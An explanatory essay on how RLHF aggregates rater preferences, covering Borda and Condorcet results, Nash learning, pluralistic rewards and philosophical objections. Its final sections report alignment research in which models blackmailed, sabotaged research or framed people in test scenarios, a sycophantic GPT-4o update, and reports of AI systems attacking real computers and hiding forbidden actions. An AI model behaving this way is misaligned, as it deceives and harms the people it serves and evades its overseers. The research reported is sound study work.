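| Red | | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | | 2 |

Three of the five people rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Blue therefore beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has more wins in total because all five people rank it above green. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives red a reward of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. It predicts that people choose red over blue 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of them do. If the base model names the three colours equally often, steering it toward this reward at β = 0.1 makes it answer "red" about 95 per cent of the time.

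This outcome depends on green, which nobody ranks first. If people compared only red and blue, the three-to-two majority would give blue the higher reward. Adding green reverses the order, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

### Why the fit counts wins

The *Borda count* of a text is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another text. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar voting rule in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks texts by Borda count.

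Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to a text's reward improves the fit. This requires each text's average predicted win rate to equal its actual one:

Borda(y) = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))).

The right-hand side rises as r(y) rises, so a text with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. In the colour example, the fitted rewards predict that red beats green 82 per cent of the time and blue 58 per cent. The true figures are 100 and 40 per cent. Both pairs add up to 140, so the fit matches red's total even though both predictions are wrong. Halpern and colleagues note that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation above long before anyone applied it to language models.

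The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward model can give each text any score, with a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists.

Real training departs from these conditions, and this can change which answer comes first. If some answers appear in more comparisons than others, wins against them count for more. Suppose navy joins the list and all five people rank it just below blue. Blue gains five wins over navy, for a total of 11, and now comes ahead of red, which has 9. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of paraphrases in the sample can change the reward.

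Real reward models also compute their scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Rawat explains that, under this restriction, fitting by the Bradley–Terry loss or any similar convex loss can rank one text below another that every rater likes less, whereas unrestricted Borda counting never does.

### Broad acceptance and strong feelings

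Borda counting favours texts that many people find acceptable over texts that some love and others hate. This can be useful when a model must give everyone the same answer, but critics have long complained that it rewards bland texts.

It also lets raters who understand the system gain influence by exaggerating. If two of blue's three supporters pretended to like red least, the totals would be 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, and blue would win.

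More seriously, because comparisons don't record how much people care, a reward fitted to them can override a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent each gain 10. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but raters vote 80 to 20 against it, so the fitted reward is lower when the grant is mentioned.

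Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank texts correctly by average benefit from such comparisons alone. The fitted reward ranks them correctly when disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every text. They add that giving full weight to the strongest feelings could also be dangerous, because a few people with extreme views could outweigh everyone else.

One partial remedy is to predict a range of scores for each text, with a wide range indicating disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer on 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a model into giving one. Scoring each text near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness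 fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Such cautious scoring suits safety, but on a moral question it would lower the score of any position that divides the raters.

### One judge for each pair

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, as blue does in the colour example. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the fitted reward always puts a Condorcet winner first if exactly one person judges each pair, which seems to contradict that example. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since a second judgment of each pair would double the cost of labelling.

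Both theorems are correct. With one judge per pair, a text's Borda count is the share of rivals it beats. A text that beats all of them therefore has the highest possible count, although the "majority" behind each win is only one person.

If we pick a judge at random from the five people for each pair of colours, red comes first 40 per cent of the time and blue 36 per cent. In the remaining 24 per cent, the three judgments form a cycle and the colours tie. The theorem's guarantee covers majorities in the dataset, which may differ from majorities in the population. In the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues quote, one labeller ranks between four and nine answers to a prompt, so the winner for that prompt is that labeller's favourite. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts will average over the labellers of those prompts, which probably moves it back toward the Borda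 count.

For pairs with several judges, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the individual verdicts with the majority's before fitting the reward. The reward then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. Blue wins two votes, red one and green none. Developers often take majority votes already to remove noise. The drawback is that a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous one.

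### When majorities go round in circles

A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. By two votes to one, the group prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. The group's preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, barring ties, some reward agrees with every majority preference if and only if there are no Condorcet cycles. They also prove that, with at least three raters, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

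If three people rank 300 texts at random, the chance of at least one majority cycle is at least about 99.7 per cent. Any given three texts form a cycle with probability 1/18. If the 300 texts are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

People don't rank texts completely at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to a model in which better texts tend to rank higher. Each person fills first place by drawing a text with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place the same way from the remaining texts, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many texts there are. This model is more realistic, but two assumptions still make cycles more likely than they may be in practice.

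First, each person draws a ranking independently, with no shared outlook beyond the weights, but real opinions often have more structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters never produces a cycle if the options lie along a single scale and everyone prefers options nearer to their own ideal. Raters who differ only in how blunt they like a reply to be fit this pattern. Moral disagreements often have more than one dimension, so cycles can occur.

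Second, the limits on the weights mean that a large set must contain many texts of similar quality. That is plausible for paraphrases, but a cycle among paraphrases does little harm. The theorem also counts cycles among terrible answers and cycles made of 51 per cent majorities. For choosing an answer, it matters more whether any text beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show that the probability that such a text exists also falls toward zero, but much more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks like 1/√n for three raters and n texts, and nearly like 1/n for many raters.

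*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between elections and RLHF affect how classical theorems apply. One difference is that a reward model cannot represent a preference cycle among texts it treats as identical. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different texts as the same, and the other from preferences that no single reward can match. A more detailed representation reduces the first part and tends to increase the second. In their tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Inconsistency among raters therefore seems to be a real source of error, though the second part also includes inconsistencies milder than a full cycle.

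### How much people lose on average

When majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can agree with every majority, but people don't necessarily end up much worse off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss directly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each text has a value between 0 and 1 for each user and that each user's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, across populations of users, of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers.

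Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose users pick a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. If each user judges only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least about 2.5, so in the worst population users get at most about 40 per cent of the average value they could have had. This happens because a user's chance of choosing a reply is not proportional to how much more the user values it than the alternative, so populations with the same voting shares can have different average values.

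Nash learning, described below, nearly achieves this minimum when choices are decisive. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, its worst case can grow exponentially as choices become more decisive, and it is unbounded for some ways of selecting the pairs. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

These are worst cases, and a later paper is more reassuring. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the texts people compare and the texts the base model writes. When the two match and developers cap the rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers therefore have a practical reason to collect comparisons of the base model's own outputs.

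All these results treat average value as the goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends that goal with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every individual and the group satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone must still decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss. The theorem also concerns utilities over gambles, while the paper applies it to utilities over outcomes that are certain.

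### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over texts, used instead of a score for each text. If one text comes from the maximal lottery and another from any other distribution, a random rater prefers the first at least half the time, counting a tie as half a win. In the five-person example, it always gives blue, whether or not green is on the list. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour a third of the time.

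When the majorities in a cycle are unequal, the maximal lottery gives the answers unequal probabilities. If 60 per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C and 80 per cent prefer C to A, the lottery picks A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. A policy that always gives the same answer, whether A, B or C, would win half of its contests against this lottery.

A maximal lottery is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a text and a random rater picks the winner. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Google DeepMind's *Nash learning from human feedback* turns this game into a training method. One network predicts which of two texts people would prefer, and a language model learns to write texts that beat those of an opposing model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates maximal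 lotteries. In their controlled experiments, it followed majorities, handled cyclic preferences and resisted the influence of irrelevant options better than standard RLHF.

Nash learning, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning always gives the fourth. Because it too uses only vote shares, it would also drop the advice about the Pell Grant. Giving up the single reward has a practical drawback as well, because methods such as best-of-N need a score for each text.

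*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule meant to represent a population's views proportionally. The rule has an adjustable parameter, and the resulting policy is guaranteed to rank texts as the majorities do only as that parameter approaches infinity. A designer who wants both proportional representation and majority rule therefore has to compromise.

### Several rewards instead of one

A set of rewards can represent opinions that no single reward fits. In the colour example, one reward could rank the colours red, green, blue, with a weight of 0.4, and another could rank them blue, red, green, with a weight of 0.6. For every pair of colours, the total weight of the rewards that rank one colour higher then equals the share of people who prefer that colour. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this property *pairwise calibration*.

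A small set of rewards is provably enough for approximate calibration, and the number needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every voting share known. A practical method adds one reward at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. In experiments, the resulting sets matched the spread of opinion better than the best possible single reward.

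A calibrated set need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of the raters rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. The same happens if half rank A, C, B and the other half rank B, C, A. The two populations therefore have identical voting shares, even though everyone ranks B second in the first population and no one does in the other.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose training one policy for each reward and suggest three ways to use the results. A program can show the user several policies' answers or combine them into one; let the user choose a policy; or pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight. All three require extra training and storage, and each has other drawbacks. Combining the answers requires another rule for settling disagreements, and letting users choose may only confirm what they already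 believe. Random selection preserves variety across many conversations, but a person who asks for advice once may receive a view that few people hold.

A calibrated set may also contain extreme views. The same paper proves that developers can remove rewards that conflict unusually often with the population's judgments, with only a limited loss of calibration. But a view that most people reject may still be right, so this could remove a moral reformer's view along with a cruel one.

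### Whether preferences are the right thing to count

All these methods try to represent raters' preferences more faithfully. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that this is the wrong target. They think people say they want accuracy and honesty but often reward flattery, confident errors and answers that fit their prejudices, so better aggregation would only reproduce these faults more exactly. In a place where bribery is normal, for example, they say a model trained on local approval would learn to help arrange bribes.

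Kazeev and Phan propose fixed minimum requirements for every model. Competence is the objective, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a model may pursue it. Developers would measure these qualities against outside standards, such as forecasting scores or patients' recovery, instead of raters' approval. Models that meet the requirements could adapt to different languages, customs and legitimate trade-offs between values. Kazeev and Phan reject a proposal by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors to have the people affected negotiate standards for AI, because the negotiators may hold values that violate the minimum requirements.

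Pluralists, who want AI to reflect the range of values people hold, can reply that somebody must choose the minimum standards. Halpern and colleagues make this point in their 2026 survey about the written principles that some developers use to train models. Those principles themselves come from combining preferences, and someone must use discretion when they conflict. Kazeev and Phan answer that their standards refer to facts outside anyone's opinion. This is convincing for a forecast but less so for honesty, where they accept a standard stricter than society's but not absolute as a workable compromise.

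Kazeev and Phan are closer to the pluralists than their paper's title suggests. They acknowledge that leading pluralist proposals already include limits, and they object mainly to treating those limits as secondary. Their case is strongest where outside evidence can show that raters are wrong, as with the GPT-4o update, in which users' approval helped make the model sycophantic. But outside evidence often cannot settle a moral disagreement. For example, advice to go home to care for an ageing parent and advice to stay abroad and pay for care can both be accurate, honest and lawful. A model that must recommend one still needs a way to choose between the people who favour each.

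## Philosophical objections to one scale of value, and the replies

Some philosophers would object to scoring replies about the ageing parent on one scale even if all the raters agreed on the facts and cared about the same things. A parent's comfort and a career may be too different to measure in the same unit, and there may be no best choice between them. Other objections are that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it, and that a record of what people chose cannot show what is right. More data or a fairer voting rule would not answer these objections, because they concern what the score means.

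### Values without a common unit

Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable if no unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if no comparison holds between them, such as one being better or the two being equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recommends the same usage, though many authors treat the two words as synonyms. The difference matters for this argument against a single reward:

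1. Justice and mercy share no unit of measurement.
2. A reward that scores replies involving both fixes how much of one makes up for a loss of the other.
3. Nobody has endorsed that rate of exchange.
4. The reward therefore imposes trade-offs that nobody endorsed.

Writers usually cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin for the first premise. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes Berlin to show that such values have no correct weights, and infers that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function puts all outcomes in order, and Spizzirri thinks values without a common measure have no such order. Chang rejects this step because people can rank things first, second and third without any unit for the gaps between them.

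Berlin may not have meant this. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that Berlin applied the word "incommensurable" to values that people cannot fully achieve together, as when justice requires punishing a criminal and mercy favors forgiveness. On that reading, his point counts against a reward that measures only justice or only mercy, but not against a number that records a considered balance of the two.

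Chang also uses justice and mercy as an example. Even if no unit measures both, justice may be better than mercy at keeping a state secure and legitimate, while mercy may be the better way of being godly. Particular acts and policies can be even easier to compare. For example, a policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Chang considers any comparison incomplete without a respect in which one thing is better, such as legitimacy or godliness.

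Raters often have to decide for themselves in which respect to compare two replies. Two raters may agree that a stern reply is more just and a gentle one more merciful, yet vote differently because one was thinking of fairness to the victim and the other of kindness to the offender. The dataset then records a disagreement, although the raters answered different questions. Specifying the respect in the instructions would remove some of these false disagreements.

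Chang's account also gives a reason to compare whole replies rather than give each value a fixed weight. Happiness may generally contribute more to a good life than the pleasures of taste, but the best meal of someone's life may contribute more than a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. A rubric that always gives happiness 5 points and taste 2 cannot reflect this unless its judge also grades how much of each is present. The second premise therefore holds fully for weighted sums, but a reward fitted to comparisons of whole replies can weigh mercy against justice differently in each case.

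The objection keeps some force even there, because steering depends on the size of the gap between rewards. Suppose everyone agrees that the merciful reply is better in a particular case. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of producing it rather than the just reply by 2.7, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. Agreement that the merciful reply is better gives no reason to choose one gap over the other. In RLHF, the gap reflects how consistently raters prefer one reply, not how much mercy or justice it contains.

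Chang concludes that where values lack a common unit, methods such as expected utility theory and cost–benefit analysis are at best crude heuristics. Defenders of a single number can answer that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method builds a unit from a person's preferences among gambles, without assuming one in advance. But raters almost never compare gambles, so the third premise is largely right about current practice. Chang (2013) reports that Aristotle denied that money could measure every value but suggested that a stipulated currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. A reward is best seen as a currency of this kind, useful as long as someone keeps checking the values it assigns.

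McCay's summary of the 2025 article *Apples and Oranges* argues that such conflicts could slow the automation of legal work, where lawyers weigh justice against efficiency and rights against risk. McCay says a system that could not resolve them rationally would have only "superishintelligence". But human judges face the same conflicts and still have to rule. For a model, declining to answer is also a choice, and the user bears its consequences. McCay's conclusion therefore depends on whether machines handle these choices worse than people do, and McCay proposes a kind of Turing test to find out.

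Even when a choice is unavoidable, some ways of choosing can be better than others. One judge's rough balance of justice and mercy affects the cases in one court, and other judges may balance them differently, while a single reward applies the same balance in every conversation with the model. This is a reason to make the balance public and let it vary where people reasonably differ, though a rule would still be needed to decide how it varies.

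### Choices with no best option

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the student knows exactly what each choice would achieve. The choice would still be hard, because neither option is better and a small improvement to one would not settle it. (Wang calls such options incommensurable. In the terms used here they are incomparable, though Chang would call some of them "on a par", which she counts as a way of being comparable.)

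Wang argues that a system designed as an optimiser cannot recognise a choice of this kind:

1. An optimiser with several objectives either combines them into one number or lists the options that no other option beats on every objective.
2. With one number, each option scores higher than, lower than or the same as any other, so no pair ever registers as incomparable.
3. The list of unbeaten options mixes hard choices with easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both appear on it, because the cake is better in one respect.
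4. An optimiser therefore cannot tell a hard choice from an easy one or from a tie.

Wang cites a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, such as ranking patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The results showed which rules were worse than another in every respect, and the researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Whichever rule the policymakers adopt, the program will always rank all the patients and never flag a case as hard.

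A language model, by contrast, can write that a choice is hard. Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to such models, but doubts for a different reason that they face hard choices at all. Wang argues that a model asked about two cities is only predicting text in the role of someone deciding, and has no wish of its own for good weather or cheap seafood.

More important for steering text, the reward ranks replies, not the lives they describe. Suppose a model can give one of three replies to a user with the student's dilemma. "Join the fight" and "Stay with her" each have a reward of 0.4 and a base probability of 0.45. The third reply, with a reward of 1.0 and a base probability of 0.10, explains that neither course is better and describes what the user would give up by choosing each. At β = 0.1, the third reply's odds against each of the others rise by a factor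 of e⁶, or about 403, and its probability rises to about 98 per cent. Steering by a complete ranking of replies can therefore favour a reply that ranks neither course above the other.

Wang's argument therefore holds for a planner that outputs a route or a list of patients, but it does not show that a reward prevents a language model from identifying hard choices. A model's ability to identify them correctly has to be tested rather than assumed, because OSS-120B never answered "can't decide" in the earlier experiment. Rewarding the words "this is a hard choice" could also teach a model to use them whenever a question is sensitive. A fair test would mix hard choices with easy ones, ties and cases where only the facts are uncertain.

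Wang doubts that anyone could collect the labels for such a test on a large scale, because few people know the concept of incommensurability and a small group of trained experts would not be representative. But raters may not need the concept. One could ask them which option is better, then ask again after slightly improving one of them. If raters who had no preference now choose the improved option, the two were probably equal. If they still have no preference, the options may be incomparable, or the raters may be unsure of the facts, so Wang is right that such answers cannot separate incomparability from uncertainty.

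Wang also sketches a remedy, based on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. A program could hold several reward functions, each weighting the objectives in a permissible way, and call a choice hard when the functions rank the options differently. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cheapness and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 8. Lisbon wins by 6.4 to 5.6 if cheapness gets 60 per cent of the weight, and Barcelona wins by the same margin if it gets 40 per cent. Raising Lisbon's cheapness score to 8.5 doesn't change either result, which fits the idea that a small improvement shouldn't settle a hard choice. Raising its architecture score to 7 instead makes Lisbon the winner under both sets of weights.

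This construction suggests that numbers can represent hard choices if there are several of them. But someone still has to decide which weights are permissible, and the limits of that range will be as precise as the single weight they replace. And because the reward functions will rarely all give two different options equal scores, the program would classify many choices as hard when the person is simply indifferent.

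A second argument of Wang's concerns what happens once a system has recognised a hard choice:

1. To resolve a hard choice instead of merely picking an option, an agent must come to prefer one through deliberation, and so revise its own priorities.
2. AI agents cannot revise their objectives in this way, because even systems that modify their own rewards do so under procedures that people set for human purposes.
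3. AI agents can therefore only pick arbitrarily or hand the choice to someone else.

If Sartre's student decides after reflection to join the fight, he becomes a person who puts that cause first, and a coin toss would not have changed him in the same way. But when a user asks a model for advice, the user has to live with the decision. The model's inability to resolve hard choices is hardly a defect here, because an adviser should describe the alternatives well and leave the decision open.

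Hard choices are more of a problem when a system must act and has no time to ask its user. Wang agrees that a self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice to its driver, and that picking at random is fine for small matters such as choosing a holiday. Nobody has a good answer for serious choices when there is no time to ask. Wang also doubts that machines should be able to rewrite their own priorities, since they may then drift from their users' priorities and become harder to interpret.

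### What a bare preference leaves out

The word "cruel" describes conduct as causing needless suffering and condemns it at the same time. Philosophers call concepts like this *thick*, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" or "better", which evaluate without describing. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, base an objection to preference data on this distinction:

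1. A preference says only that one option is better than another.
2. People form preferences for reasons, which they usually express in thick concepts such as cruelty, fairness or health.
3. Different reasons can produce the same preference in one case and opposite preferences in another.
4. A system that learns only the preferences may therefore extend them to new cases in ways people would reject.

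One reply is that scoring a text does not remove the reasons it gives. If a model's response calls a joke cruel and explains why, the word and the explanation are still there after a reward model scores the response 0.8. A response can also describe a loss that the score does not record. In an example from Chang (2013), someone is offered a thrilling job far from close friends, and whichever choice the person makes, a gain in one value may not compensate for the loss in the other. Tan and colleagues themselves note that language models seem to learn much of the meaning of evaluative words from human text.

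This reply is correct about any single text, but the third premise concerns what a model learns from training. Suppose a user asks whether to imitate a colleague's stammer at a party. One answer is "Don't, it would be cruel," and another is "Don't, someone might film it." Raters who judge only the advice will give both the same reward, so the reward-tilted distribution keeps the two answers in the proportions the base model gave them. Training has therefore done nothing to favour the better reason. If the next user adds that nobody at the party will have a phone, the imitation would still be cruel, but the risk of being filmed would no longer be a reason to avoid it.

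Some reward models gave very low scores to the names of minority groups, which is probably a real example of this problem. A rubric can help by scoring the reasons as well as the advice. But Tan and colleagues warn that thick concepts are hard to reduce to a checklist of features. For instance, to judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

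They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept separately, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and finally decides, perhaps with some comparisons left open. This keeps the reasons available when circumstances change. They acknowledge that rewards are popular because a reward function is compact, while a complete list of comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance in new situations. They think learning a reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other.

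### From what people chose to what is right

Spizzirri raises an older difficulty, which David Hume stated in the eighteenth century:

1. Preference data record facts about what people chose.
2. Facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do.
3. Preference data alone therefore cannot settle which texts deserve a high reward.

A rater may prefer reply A because of a deep conviction, a passing mood, a wish to conform or a misreading of the question. The dataset records the same choice in each case. Spizzirri argues that collecting more such choices cannot remove the ambiguity.

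The argument is valid, but it applies equally to written principles, laws and moral education, none of which derives an "ought" from facts alone. A developer can make the data relevant by adding a premise that connects facts to an "ought", such as "The considered judgments of well-informed people are good evidence of what is right." Spizzirri replies that such assumptions only move the gap elsewhere, because they are moral commitments too. That is true, and no experiment could confirm them the way a second thermometer can confirm the first. A reward based on people's choices therefore always rests on a moral assumption, which its designers should state and defend, but the argument does not show that the assumption is false.

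Spizzirri's other main argument is that a fixed standard goes out of date because AI changes the world to which the standard applies:

1. The use of AI changes what words such as "transparency" and "consent" need to cover.
2. A fixed reward keeps the meaning they had when its designers built it.
3. The reward will therefore come to misjudge new cases.

Suppose designers reward transparency, defined as giving clear explanations. A model may later learn to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers, and the reward will still score them highly. Similarly, if consent is defined as a user's explicit agreement, users may agree to things they would otherwise have refused once a model becomes skilled at winning their trust.

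This is a good argument for revising rewards, which is all that Spizzirri claims. Spizzirri objects to "closure", the point at which a standard is no longer revised in response to the process it governs, but accepts fixed standards for limited tools under outside supervision. The paper suggests that retraining could not keep up because new judgments would still use the old concepts. That is less clear, since people do notice when a concept has split in two, as Spizzirri's examples show, and designers can then give raters new instructions.

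A standard that keeps learning from users may learn to favor flattery if users reward it, as happened with the GPT-4o update. The same problem arises in the example of consent. A model that wins unearned trust also gets good ratings, and a reward that keeps learning from those ratings will encourage the model to win more unearned trust. Revising the standard helps only if the people or tests that guide the revision are at least partly independent of the model.

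### A reward as a training signal

All these objections treat the reward as a statement of how valuable a text is. The strongest general reply denies this:

1. In training, a reward serves only to make some texts more likely and others less likely.
2. After training, the developer can discard the reward, and users deal only with the model.
3. What matters is therefore how the model behaves and reasons, not whether the number measures value.

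A mark of 14 out of 20 helps a pupil write better essays, even though it doesn't capture everything in the essay. Similarly, a model trained with single numbers could learn to weigh justice against mercy case by case. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers already use "reward" in several senses, including how desirable a state is, a biological signal that promotes learning, and a device for marking out a goal. The reward that made half of a model's biographies about women was a reward in the last sense, and it didn't measure how good each biography was.

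This reply answers the claim that a reward must measure justice and mercy in a common unit. It doesn't apply to best-of-N and other decoding methods, which use the reward to choose every output. It also doesn't help if the reward favours the wrong texts, because training reproduces the reward's errors however the reward is interpreted. Finally, it assumes that a model trained on some cases will handle new ones well. This assumption is the point at issue in the objection about thick concepts, and it can be tested.

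### Training on reasons

Anthropic has published a constitution, a document that sets out how its Claude models should act and why. Its study *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the trials on average. The researchers trained copies of it on different texts and repeated the tests.

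| Training texts | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Claude resists and explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, Claude always did the right thing in the training texts. To get the fuller explanations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the answers, then removed them before training. They also tried selecting examples by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked worse than just checking that Claude had resisted. They suspect the preference model was bad at evaluating such situations.

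The advice in the last row is the most informative case because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only comments. About 3 million tokens of it matched the result from 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of misconduct. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer in light of the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

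These results support the third premise of Tan and colleagues. Examples of the right action taught the model much less than examples that included good reasons. The comparison is imperfect, though. The better examples may have differed in more than their reasoning, because the extra instructions told the model to be honest, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers also tried several sets of instructions and reported the best result on the same tests.

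In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, so written reasons and numerical rewards can work together. But the beliefs the models reported as Claude's still differed from those they reported as their own, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character they had learned about.

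Like training on reasons, training methods selected by their scores can have effects that carry over to new situations when good tests exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that improved scores on safety benchmarks. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark kept out of the search and in longer conversations. This does not show that scores can replace reasons, because the scores guided the choice of method, and the methods could use any kind of text, including text that gives reasons.

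Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives reasons for caution in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that researchers increasingly need to examine models' internal mechanisms to understand misbehaviour and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. These incidents are compatible with the earlier results, which covered a few scenarios and mostly older models, and Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests could miss other kinds of misconduct.

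Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' training texts were explanations addressed to users, and a model could learn to write such explanations while something else determines its actions. Their tests measured actions as well as words, so the improvement was more than a change of style. But nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and no comparable experiment has shown that training on reasons helps a model with a choice like the one Sartre's student faced, where good reasons support both sides.
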